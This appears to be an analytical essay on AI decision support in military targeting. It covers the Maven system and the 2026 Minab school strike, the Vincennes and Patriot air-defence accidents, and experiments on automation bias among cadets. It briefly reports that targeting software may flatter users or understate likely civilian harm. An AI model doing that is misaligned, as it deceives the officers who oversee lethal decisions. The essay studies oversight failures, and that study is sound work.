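The evidence about the target data is much stronger, because anyone can check part of it against satellite images. The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the US had identified the whole site as military. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis showing that a wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Guard's naval base remained less than 100 yards away. By 2018, commercial images showed brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings at the school. Officials told Bloomberg that the visible changes went back almost a decade, so the US record was about that far out of date.

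At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and in 2019 logged remarks about them in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that later reviews of the building also failed to correct the database. This was a basic failure of intelligence fusion, because information the government held did not reach the people choosing targets.

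Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, went into Maven with other potential targets and emerged as a recommendation for the first day. They blamed an accumulation of smaller decisions:

- The administration's demand for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalize targets.
- Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.
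- Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and Central Command's own team from ten people to one.
- No member of those teams reviewed the site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning.

CNN's sources made the more serious accusation that senior commanders had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets, and that this led directly to the strike. If so, some commanders knew of the general problem even if nobody had warned them about this building. CNN and Bloomberg may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement that the data was out of date does not count as two independent confirmations.

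#### What part AI played

There is no public evidence that a computer-vision model mistook the school for a military building, or that Maven malfunctioned. The false classification came from a record made by people, and a slower staff using the same database could have made the same mistake. Palantir said it was "not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contracts describe them.

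That is a fair defense of the software but a weaker one of how Central Command used it. When the process takes hours, several people have a reason to open the file and look at a recent image. If Maven does most of the work in minutes and its users assume it has checked the age of the data, they may never look. The old record was probably the main cause, and haste and misplaced confidence in Maven removed chances to catch it.

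Those chances would have required little staff time. Giving each of 1,000 targets ten more minutes with a current satellite image takes about 167 hours of work, which 21 analysts can do in one eight-hour day. Central Command's former team of ten would have needed about two days. Analysts could have done some of this work in the hours that Maven saved on preparing lists. Bloomberg found it unclear whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the site, but such reviews look for features like a soccer pitch and painted walls. Dropping one building from a list of 1,000 would hardly have weakened the opening attack.

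AI might have helped here too. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. A program can repeat this check just before every launch, which no staff has time to do. But it would have missed the 2019 note unless someone had also connected it to the system that held the note.

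#### The UN findings

In a report published on 17 September 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack on the school. Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The mission found that the US had not done so and had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN summary in Global Issues, describes the school as clearly identifiable.

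The mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the naval base. The advocacy site YAC News quotes more of the report in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base. The first missile to hit the school struck the lower floor, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved.

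The report is not legally binding. The White House and the State Department rejected it, mainly by attacking the Human Rights Council, which had appointed the mission. The legal scholar Gabor Rona makes a more useful criticism in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), arguing that the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

The UN's account differs from Bloomberg's on a point that matters for speed. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters article in The Straits Times, reports that the mission found the US had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources described a building still on file as a Guard facility. Both could be true, since a report of a commander's presence would seem more credible if the database listed the building as military.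 But a commander may leave within the hour, which would have given the US a reason to hurry that the building alone would not.

Nobody has established publicly whether Maven's ranking or a person's choice put the school on the first day's list, what each reviewer saw, or how long they spent on it. A complete log of who opened the file, and when, would settle much of this. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the same hearing as Mysyshyn that policymakers should ask whether they can audit an AI system's decisions afterward. Mysyshyn warned that an approval button "alone does not demonstrate" control, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that a compressed kill chain can make it hard to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

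### Accuracy across the campaign

One disastrous strike is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the campaign's strike totals come without a count of mistakes. Some other evidence is worrying. In October 2026, more than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about what they called a continued pattern of civilian casualties. Manson described an Army targeter who began as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", and she thinks the pace is eroding people's ability to cross-check. The Pentagon says commanders always make the final decision, which can be true even if people are less able to cross-check.

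Striking more targets produces more mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. If one target record in 500 is badly out of date and nobody catches it, a campaign against 1,300 targets would include two or three strikes based on outdated records, while one against 13,000 would include 26. A force that strikes ten times as many targets needs one-tenth the error rate to keep the number of mistakes from rising, so it has to use at least some of the time it saves for checking.

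Identifying targets correctly is also only part of accuracy. The UN mission found that a strike the same day on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, which it said killed 22 civilians, was a second war crime. Central Command denies striking the city. According to Rona's summary of the finding, the fault lay in choosing a missile that scatters fragments over a wide area. A perfect database would not prevent that kind of harm, but software that recommends weapons could make it more or less likely, depending on how its designers weigh harm to nearby civilians.

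### Effect on the course of the war

Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the aim of its AI work was "making better decisions faster", ExecutiveGov reported. The strongest sign that it worked in Iran would be an enemy too disorganized to respond, which was the goal of the first day's strikes. The White House counted more than 2,000 command and control targets among those struck in the first 38 days.

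Iran still responded on a large scale. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* quotes an Army report calling the attacks on American bases in the opening hours the most intense sustained aerial attack on US forces since the Second World War. Defenders intercepted most of them, but a drone killed six soldiers at a command post in Kuwait on 1 March. The first day's strikes therefore did not paralyze Iran, though they may have weakened its response considerably, because some of the launchers and headquarters they hit would otherwise have been used in it.

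Maven's contribution is even harder to isolate, because the US also had surprise, an ally with its own air force, and a large stock of cruise missiles. A slower staff with the same weapons might have struck fewer targets on the first day and chosen them better, or it might have let many of the mobile ones escape. In July, more than four months after the war began, CNN still referred to commanders launching strikes against Iran. By then the length of the fighting depended on political decisions in Washington and Tehran at least as much as on how quickly Central Command could process targets.

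## Air and missile defence, where people have seconds

Militaries let machines act with less supervision in air defence than in most other work because a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has only seconds to respond, while planners choosing a building to bomb can usually take another ten minutes. They have done so since the 1980s, so air defence has the longest record of decisions made at machine speed.

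### How long a crew has

The time to decide is whatever remains of the missile's flight after the equipment has done its part:

time to decide = (detection distance − last safe distance) / missile speed − tracking time − launch and interceptor flight time

In an illustrative case, a ship's radar picks up a low-flying missile 30 kilometers away, and the crew has to hit it before it comes within 6 kilometers. At 300 meters a second, the missile covers those 24 kilometers in 80 seconds. If the radar and software take 10 seconds to establish a reliable track, and the interceptor takes 12 seconds to launch and reach the missile, the crew has 58 seconds to decide. Against a missile three times as fast, the crew has less than five seconds, a reduction of more than 90%, because the equipment still takes 22 seconds.

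Deciding sooner can also leave time for a second shot. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, whether or not earlier shots missed, a crew that fires once at each of ten missiles lets two through on average. Firing again at the ones it missed cuts that average to 0.4.

Hawley (2017), a critic of how the US Army has used automation, draws in *Patriot Wars* on more than 35 years of work as a psychologist on the Army's Patriot missile system. He still thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive together. People who insist on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, so trusting the machine too little is also dangerous.

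### What Aegis and Patriot do

Aegis is the US Navy's system for connecting a warship's radar, computers and missiles. It follows many objects at once and gives each a numbered track with its course, speed and altitude. It also sends a coded radio signal, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which an aircraft's transponder replies automatically. An aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile, since its transponder may have failed.

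Crews can also give Aegis rules, which the Navy calls doctrine. In 1988, under one rule on the cruiser USS Vincennes, the system labeled an unidentified object "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Firing the ship's long-range missiles still took a series of button presses and the turn of a key, but its close-in defenses could work more independently. On the day the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the crew had one of these close-in weapons in automatic mode with a "hold fire" order in place.

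Patriot defends areas on land against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize an engagement before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected would have been a threat, but Patriot operates in lower airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Patriot's rules were "brittle", meaning they handled ambiguous cases unreliably. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In 1991, Iraqi Scud missiles left crews too little time to use any other mode, and Hawley thinks the experience made the Army complacent about using automatic mode.

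### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The US Department of Defense published his report as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Times in the table are GMT, and distances are in nautical miles.

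| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet | Labeled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | One officer called out "possible" commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire |
| 06:53 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet | Began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
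| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,300 feet | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Launched the first of two missiles |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

The airliner climbed throughout, and its transponder never sent the military code. An operator had left his IFF equipment pointed at the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which civil and military aircraft shared, for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. He probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground there.

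The reports of a descent are harder to explain. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort information to fit that expectation. Fogarty also thought that an operator might have read out the decreasing distance to the airliner and others might have mistaken it for altitude. Several of the crew later remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through only about half a minute after the first missile hit it.

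The crew was under severe pressure. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots sent books and equipment flying. More than seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire, but Captain Will Rogers learned of the possible threat only about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided. General George Crist, who led Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

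Lack of time does not fully explain the mistake. Crist noted that Rogers's air-defense adviser could have checked the altitude by glancing at the console in front of him. The adviser trusted the people making the reports instead. Rogers had moved this experienced officer to his side, which left a less experienced one at the ship's own air-defense post and removed a possible second check. The correct altitude was available elsewhere on the ship, but the large screens Rogers watched could not show altitude as it changed.

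Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from Aegis. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude would have been decisive, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings, and could have attacked even while climbing. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more likely, because Rogers had already held fire at 20 miles when he lacked electronic evidence of a fighter. He was still weighing the evidence, so a correct altitude could have changed his mind.

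A faster weapon would not have helped. The first launch came 17 seconds after the key was turned, and 14 of those seconds passed before an operator pressed the last button. Automating the steps up to that point would have removed 14 seconds in which someone could still have stopped the launch.

The false picture persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its usual air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found all three claims wrong. He also found no negligence by US personnel, and said Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near the fighting. The US military was judging its own conduct, but the tapes make its account of the flight much more reliable than the crew's memories.

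### Patriot's two friendly-fire shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the Patriot system had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said the battery was following its rules for self-defense and that the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system contributed.

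The classification rules made it easier to mistake the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. According to an extract from the official summary, copied in the forum thread *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)* (2004), the rules covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The Tornado matched them as it began its descent. The British inquiry thought the Army should have used much tighter criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

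The battery crew had few ways to discover the error. *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (The Times, 2004) reports that they had 60 seconds to decide. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in autonomous mode for a reason involving its communications equipment, and lists firing doctrine and training as other key factors. The Register (2004) reports that the British findings also described the soldiers as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology.

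Commanders then added a safeguard that contributed to the next accident. Hawley explains that they left Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The false track led the interceptor to a US Navy F/A-18, which its seeker detected. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

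An officer controlled the standby switch but either did not know or did not remember what changing it would do. An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found wider failures. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. In laboratory experiments, psychologists have found a similar tendency to defer to machines.

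The same board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

Both judgements can be right because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties, but the two losses made up 18% of its 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, the same two losses would have made up about 0.2%. Automatic fire is therefore much easier to justify during a heavy attack than when almost everything in the sky is friendly. The problem is worse for nuclear warning, because real attacks are so rare that nearly every alarm will be false, like the Soviet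 one of September 1983 described in *Army of None*.

The officers on the Vincennes in 1988 should have trusted their computer more, and the Patriot crews in 2003 should have trusted theirs less, but checking against another source would have helped in both cases. The Vincennes had such a source on a nearby console, while the Patriot crews needed better links to other radars and headquarters.

### What the military changed

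After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended adding an option to display altitude on the large screens and fixing the IFF equipment that had stayed pointed at the airport. He also wanted live-fire exercises to include drones that flew like airliners. Crist said he would correct guidance that told crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". These measures addressed the causes well, but the recommendations are not proof that the Navy carried them out.

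Immediately after the second Patriot accident, the Air Force overcorrected. It took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense, unless it approved the specific engagement. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such approval. Patriot caused no more friendly-fire losses in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles arrived, so the restriction was not tested against them. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions remained.

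The Army later increased oversight of decisions to fire and taught operators to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But training had not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

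Watching a reliable machine also leaves operators poorly prepared for its rare mistakes. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

*Machine Failing* (2024) links both the Vincennes and Patriot accidents to the way the military buys and develops software. Hawley makes a similar complaint. The Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements first, then builds, tests and fields a system in sequence. By the time crews discover that a display or firing rule does not suit their work, it is hard to change.

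Missile crews have shot down other airliners since 1988. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and the Ukrainian airliner PS752 in 2020 alongside the Vincennes and Patriot cases.

### Missiles and drones in large numbers

Iran's attacks on American bases in 2026 came much closer to the heavy assault that Patriot's designers had expected, and defenders intercepted most of them. This is good evidence that air defense can work against a large attack, but it does not show how much automation contributed, because the result also depended on early warning and the supply of interceptors.

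American and Israeli aircraft were flying combat missions during the same campaign, so defenders had to deal with many threats without hitting friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board had expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft defense in this way, and had recommended more human control over Patriot's major actions.

Drones call for a different division of work than ballistic missiles do, because their number strains a crew more than their speed does. In the earlier example, a single drone flying at 50 meters a second would leave a crew more than seven minutes to decide. A slow drone is also easier than a ballistic missile to confuse with a friendly aircraft.

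A commander could approve an area and a period instead of each shot, for example by closing a stretch of sky to friendly aircraft for ten minutes and letting software engage anything that enters it. Friendly pilots would need a safe route home, which the board also recommended. A pilot could still miss the warning, so crews would need a quick way to stop firing.

### Why planning and land targets differ

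The case for automatic air defense depends on two conditions that are much less common elsewhere, and neither applied to the school in Minab. An incoming missile's speed and path provide a lot of information about it, and waiting too long means being hit.

Air defence also involves fewer choices. A crew mainly has to decide whether an object is a threat, whether to fire and which weapon to use. A brigade planning a river crossing has to choose routes, timing and supplies, and decide how much risk the mission justifies. Air defence is easier to test too, because the Navy can repeatedly fly target drones toward a ship, while an army cannot repeat a real crossing against the same enemy.

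Even quick feedback from air defence can mislead. Eight seconds after the first missile hit Iran Air 655, Aegis recorded a kill. The crew of the Vincennes then reported shooting down an F-14. Aegis could confirm that the missile had hit its target, but not whether the target was a fighter.

Some tasks on land resemble missile defence, such as protecting a base from incoming rockets. Automatic fire may be justified there if the rockets are easy to distinguish and friendly aircraft stay clear. The case for it is weaker when choosing which building to attack the next day, because the evidence is less clear and people have more time to decide.

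## Why people accept wrong machine advice

People who check target recommendations on land often have minutes or hours, but extra time helps only if they use it to look for mistakes. Suppose software misidentifies an irrigation pipe on a trailer at the edge of a field as a rocket launcher, and an officer has five minutes to approve or reject it as a target.

### How a review can fail

The officer reads the label "launcher" before looking at the picture, and it anchors the officer's judgement, so the pipe looks like a launch tube. An image from last month shows the pipe in the same place, but it is in another system, and nothing on the screen prompts the officer to open it. Forty more recommendations are waiting, and nearly all of this week's were right, so another check seems unlikely to find an error. The officer can approve with one click but, after refusing, may have to explain to a superior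 why the staff let a launcher go.

The software may also leave out a good reason to reject its advice. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems may give operators the answers they want, for example by understating the likely harm to civilians.

Fear of blame can lead an officer to accept a machine's advice or to reject it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people generally blame harmful action more than harmful inaction. By that logic, refusing a recommended strike is safer for an officer's career, because bombing a farmer would draw more blame than failing to bomb a launcher. But if the commander has demanded a thousand strikes on the first day, the officer has to justify each refusal instead.

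Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes a study of flight crews, some with automated cues and some with only a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews who had them tended to follow them, and they discussed the decision less than the other crews did. A colleague can catch what one person misses only if the two of them talk, so an army that assigns two people to a screen could get little more scrutiny than one person would provide.

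### The arithmetic of review

Maven's reported capacity of 5,000 targets a day is one every 17 seconds. If a single person approved all of them and 5% were wrong, that person would face 250 errors a day. An approver who caught half of the errors would let 125 through, and one who caught 90% would let 25 through. The error and catch rates are illustrative, and nobody has reported that one person approves everything Maven produces.

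Sharing the work among 20 officers at a time would give each of them almost six minutes per recommendation. They would have enough time but would still get bored, since each would see a wrong recommendation only about once every two hours.

People may catch a smaller share of software's errors as it becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues quote a review of earlier research, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose an improvement cuts the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to 1%, but the approver, now used to the software being right, catches 40% of errors instead of 90%. Out of 5,000 recommendations, 30 errors then get through instead of 25. The improvement reduces that number only if the approver still catches more than half of the errors.

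A suspicious approver who catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 10% of the sound recommendations turns down 700 of the original 5,000, and about two-thirds of those were right. Some of those correct recommendations would be for launchers that later fire on the approver's own side.

### West Point cadets and the general public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment on automation bias with future officers. They invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, who were all taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from an earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

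Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings, its wingtips and its tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they could see only part of the aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify it. They answered, received a recommendation, and could then keep or change their answer.

The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that source had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the recommendation was right or wrong. In some rounds participants received no recommendation. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, because in the harder ones participants sometimes could not see enough to work out the answer.

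| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not change to the right answer after correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because it covers only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public), so the cadets were clearly harder to mislead.

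They also paid attention to how much testing the adviser had undergone. Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was not, but it made little difference to them whether the adviser was human or AI. The public sample changed at almost the same rate either way, 11.7% against 11.4%. (The paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparisons are safer to rely on than the exact levels.)

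Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and teaching about AI explain the difference between the cadets and the public, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. Cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing, so many of the public may not have understood the task or tried very hard. The public survey also dates from 2022, before AI chatbots became common. A trial that gave half of a group of cadets the AI teaching and then tested them all would provide much stronger evidence.

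The experiment also differs from real targeting in ways that probably made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas an officer using Maven normally sees the recommendation first. None of them had worked for months with a system that was almost always right, or had other decisions waiting. The researchers also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it.

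Horowitz and Kahn studied a public sample of 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024). People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people who knew a little and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

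Their curve measures reliance on advice rather than mistakes, because changing an answer is the right choice when the advice is correct. It is also less certain at the upper end, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly. The cadets scored well above the public average on a slightly different version of the same scale, so their caution fits the curve. But a one-day AI course might move an army's officers to the part of the curve where reliance is highest.

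### Refusing good advice

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) studied algorithm aversion, in which people choose human forecasters over superior algorithms, and wrote that researchers knew very little about when and why this happens. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argued that people often prefer the algorithm. They cite earlier experiments in which participants agreed more with the same argument when it came from an "expert system" than from a person, even after seeing the system make mistakes.

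Both can be true because the preference depends on the task. National Law Review's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* reports that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the decision doesn't need to depend on someone's individual circumstances. On that basis, officers might readily accept software's identification of a tank but resist its judgement that a strike is worth killing a family next door.

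*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a close replica of a real targeting system and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, explains that participants approved strikes more readily if human intelligence officers, rather than software, had supplied the information, but that this difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is one study with clear limitations.

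This experiment is the most relevant to real targeting because of its participants and realistic screen. But lower approval is not necessarily a mistake, since refusing a strike that would kill many civilians may be the better decision, regardless of who or what recommended it. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were studying them. They may well have been more careful than an operator with a long queue and an impatient commander.

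True aversion was probably much rarer than the 44% and 45% that Kahn and colleagues reported. Those figures are far higher than the ones for automation bias, but they probably include many people who already agreed with the AI. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 44% of all rounds means that cadets kept their answer in more than eight out of ten rounds with correct advice. Judging by their practice scores, most of them were already right and had nothing to change. The researchers accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. The similar totals could also hide a real difference between the groups.

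An Australian experiment found that soldiers can ignore machine advice almost completely. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes how officer cadets watched 20-second clips of a person approaching a soldier and decided whether to shoot. Each clip had a correct AI label, a wrong one or none. The labels had no significant effect on the 54 cadets tested in August 2024. The researchers suspected that the video was too clear for anyone to need a label, so in September they tested 27 other cadets with darkened, blurred clips. The labels still had no significant effect, although fewer participants said they had ignored them.

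The cadets ignored the labels but still made mistakes. In one set of clear clips, the researchers' model estimates that cadets had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when a uniformed person held a rifle, but only 32% when the person held an oddly shaped camera. A wrong decision about the camera meant shooting the person holding it. Correct labels could have prevented this, but they made no measurable difference. Cadets also remained confident when they were wrong.

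Many participants reported that they stopped trusting the AI once they saw it make a mistake. This was reasonable, because half of the labels they saw were wrong. But the blurred test included only 27 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Some participants also said the clips gave them so much time that they felt no urgency.

In both cadet experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than any army would tolerate in a working system. The results may therefore apply best to soldiers using a new and unreliable tool. They may apply least to the staff who are most likely to stop checking the advice, those who have seen a good tool succeed thousands of times.

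### Reports from real targeting

The once-skeptical Army targeter who told Manson about clicking "accept, accept, accept" had little information about why the software had flagged each target, according to GZERO Media. Manson says the military knows that AI can be biased, invent information and flatter its users, but does not yet have sufficient fixes.

His account is a warning about automation bias but doesn't measure it. If 99 in 100 recommendations were right, he was right to accept most of them. A click may also have only passed a candidate to someone who checked it more thoroughly. To judge his decisions, an investigator would need to know how many of the targets he accepted were wrong and whether he could have discovered that they were.

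The most heated argument about review concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped produce lists of suspected militants in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft repeats claims from +972 Magazine that officers were allowed to kill up to twenty civilians for each junior Hamas member the system flagged, and that approval took only a few seconds. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by one of Schneier's readers, gives a total of more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the war and cites reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds.

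Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that people had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

The remedy depends on the cause of the errors. If operators approved names without thinking, they needed more time, better information or better training. But if commanders decided to accept fairly uncertain identifications, even careful operators who followed the rules would have approved many mistakes.

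A shortage of time cannot fully explain 20-second checks, if they happened. Spending ten minutes checking each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in eight working days. An army that spent 20 seconds on each name would have chosen to do so, or at least chosen not to assign the staff.

For the same reason, *Responsible Statecraft* goes too far in claiming that people cannot verify enough targets for 1,000 strikes a day. Enough reviewers with enough time can. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* takes the opposite position, calling it a misunderstanding that people approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review. As with the Minab strike, logs of each review would be much better evidence than either side's assurances.

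### What American policy requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 of 2023 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a minimum decision time or define how much evidence a person must see. This flexibility is somewhat sensible, because a ship's crew facing a missile needs a different rule from a staff choosing buildings to bomb.

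The larger gap is that the directive covers weapons, so software that only recommends targets falls largely outside it. Its requirements apply to a missile that selects its own target, but mostly not to a system that recommends 1,000 buildings to an officer who approves each in ten seconds, even if the officer's judgement contributes very little. The laws of war still apply to each strike, but they do not specify how the Pentagon should test or design the screen the officer uses.

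Witnesses raised this problem at a hearing of the US House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. According to Oliverio, Mysyshyn questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognize a bad recommendation in time to stop it. She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

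Chapa argued that policymakers should ask whether a system relies on statistical inference and what happens when it fails in a particular environment, as well as how autonomous it is. A small change in the input to such a system can produce a very different output, and people may find it hard to work out why afterward. He called for more AI education throughout the military, with special training for people who work on targeting.

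Chapa's questions are more useful than a blanket demand for a human in the loop, because a tester can answer them for a given system. Extending Directive 3000.09 to all decision support would be too broad, since it would cover even software for ordering spare parts. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates or ranks targets and require the Pentagon to measure how often reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

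### Mistakes people make without AI

Officers also choose wrong targets without machine advice, so the fair comparison is between people with software and people without it. The Australian cadets did not reliably recognize a camera, and human plans in the Air Force's DASH 3 test were typically valid less than half the time. Staff who have worked through the night may do worse than either group.

Suppose the software is right 95% of the time, and reviewers catch half of its errors while wrongly rejecting 2% of its sound recommendations. They would get 220 of 5,000 cases wrong, or 4.4%. People who work alone and are right 85% of the time would get 750 wrong. Even mediocre reviewers can therefore do much better with good software than without it.

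But people working alone would not get through 5,000 cases. If they handled 500 a day, they would make 75 mistakes, about a third as many as the faster staff. An army can truthfully report that AI has cut its error rate from 15% to 4.4%, even though the number of mistakes it makes each day has nearly tripled. An official who quotes only one of these figures gives a misleading impression.

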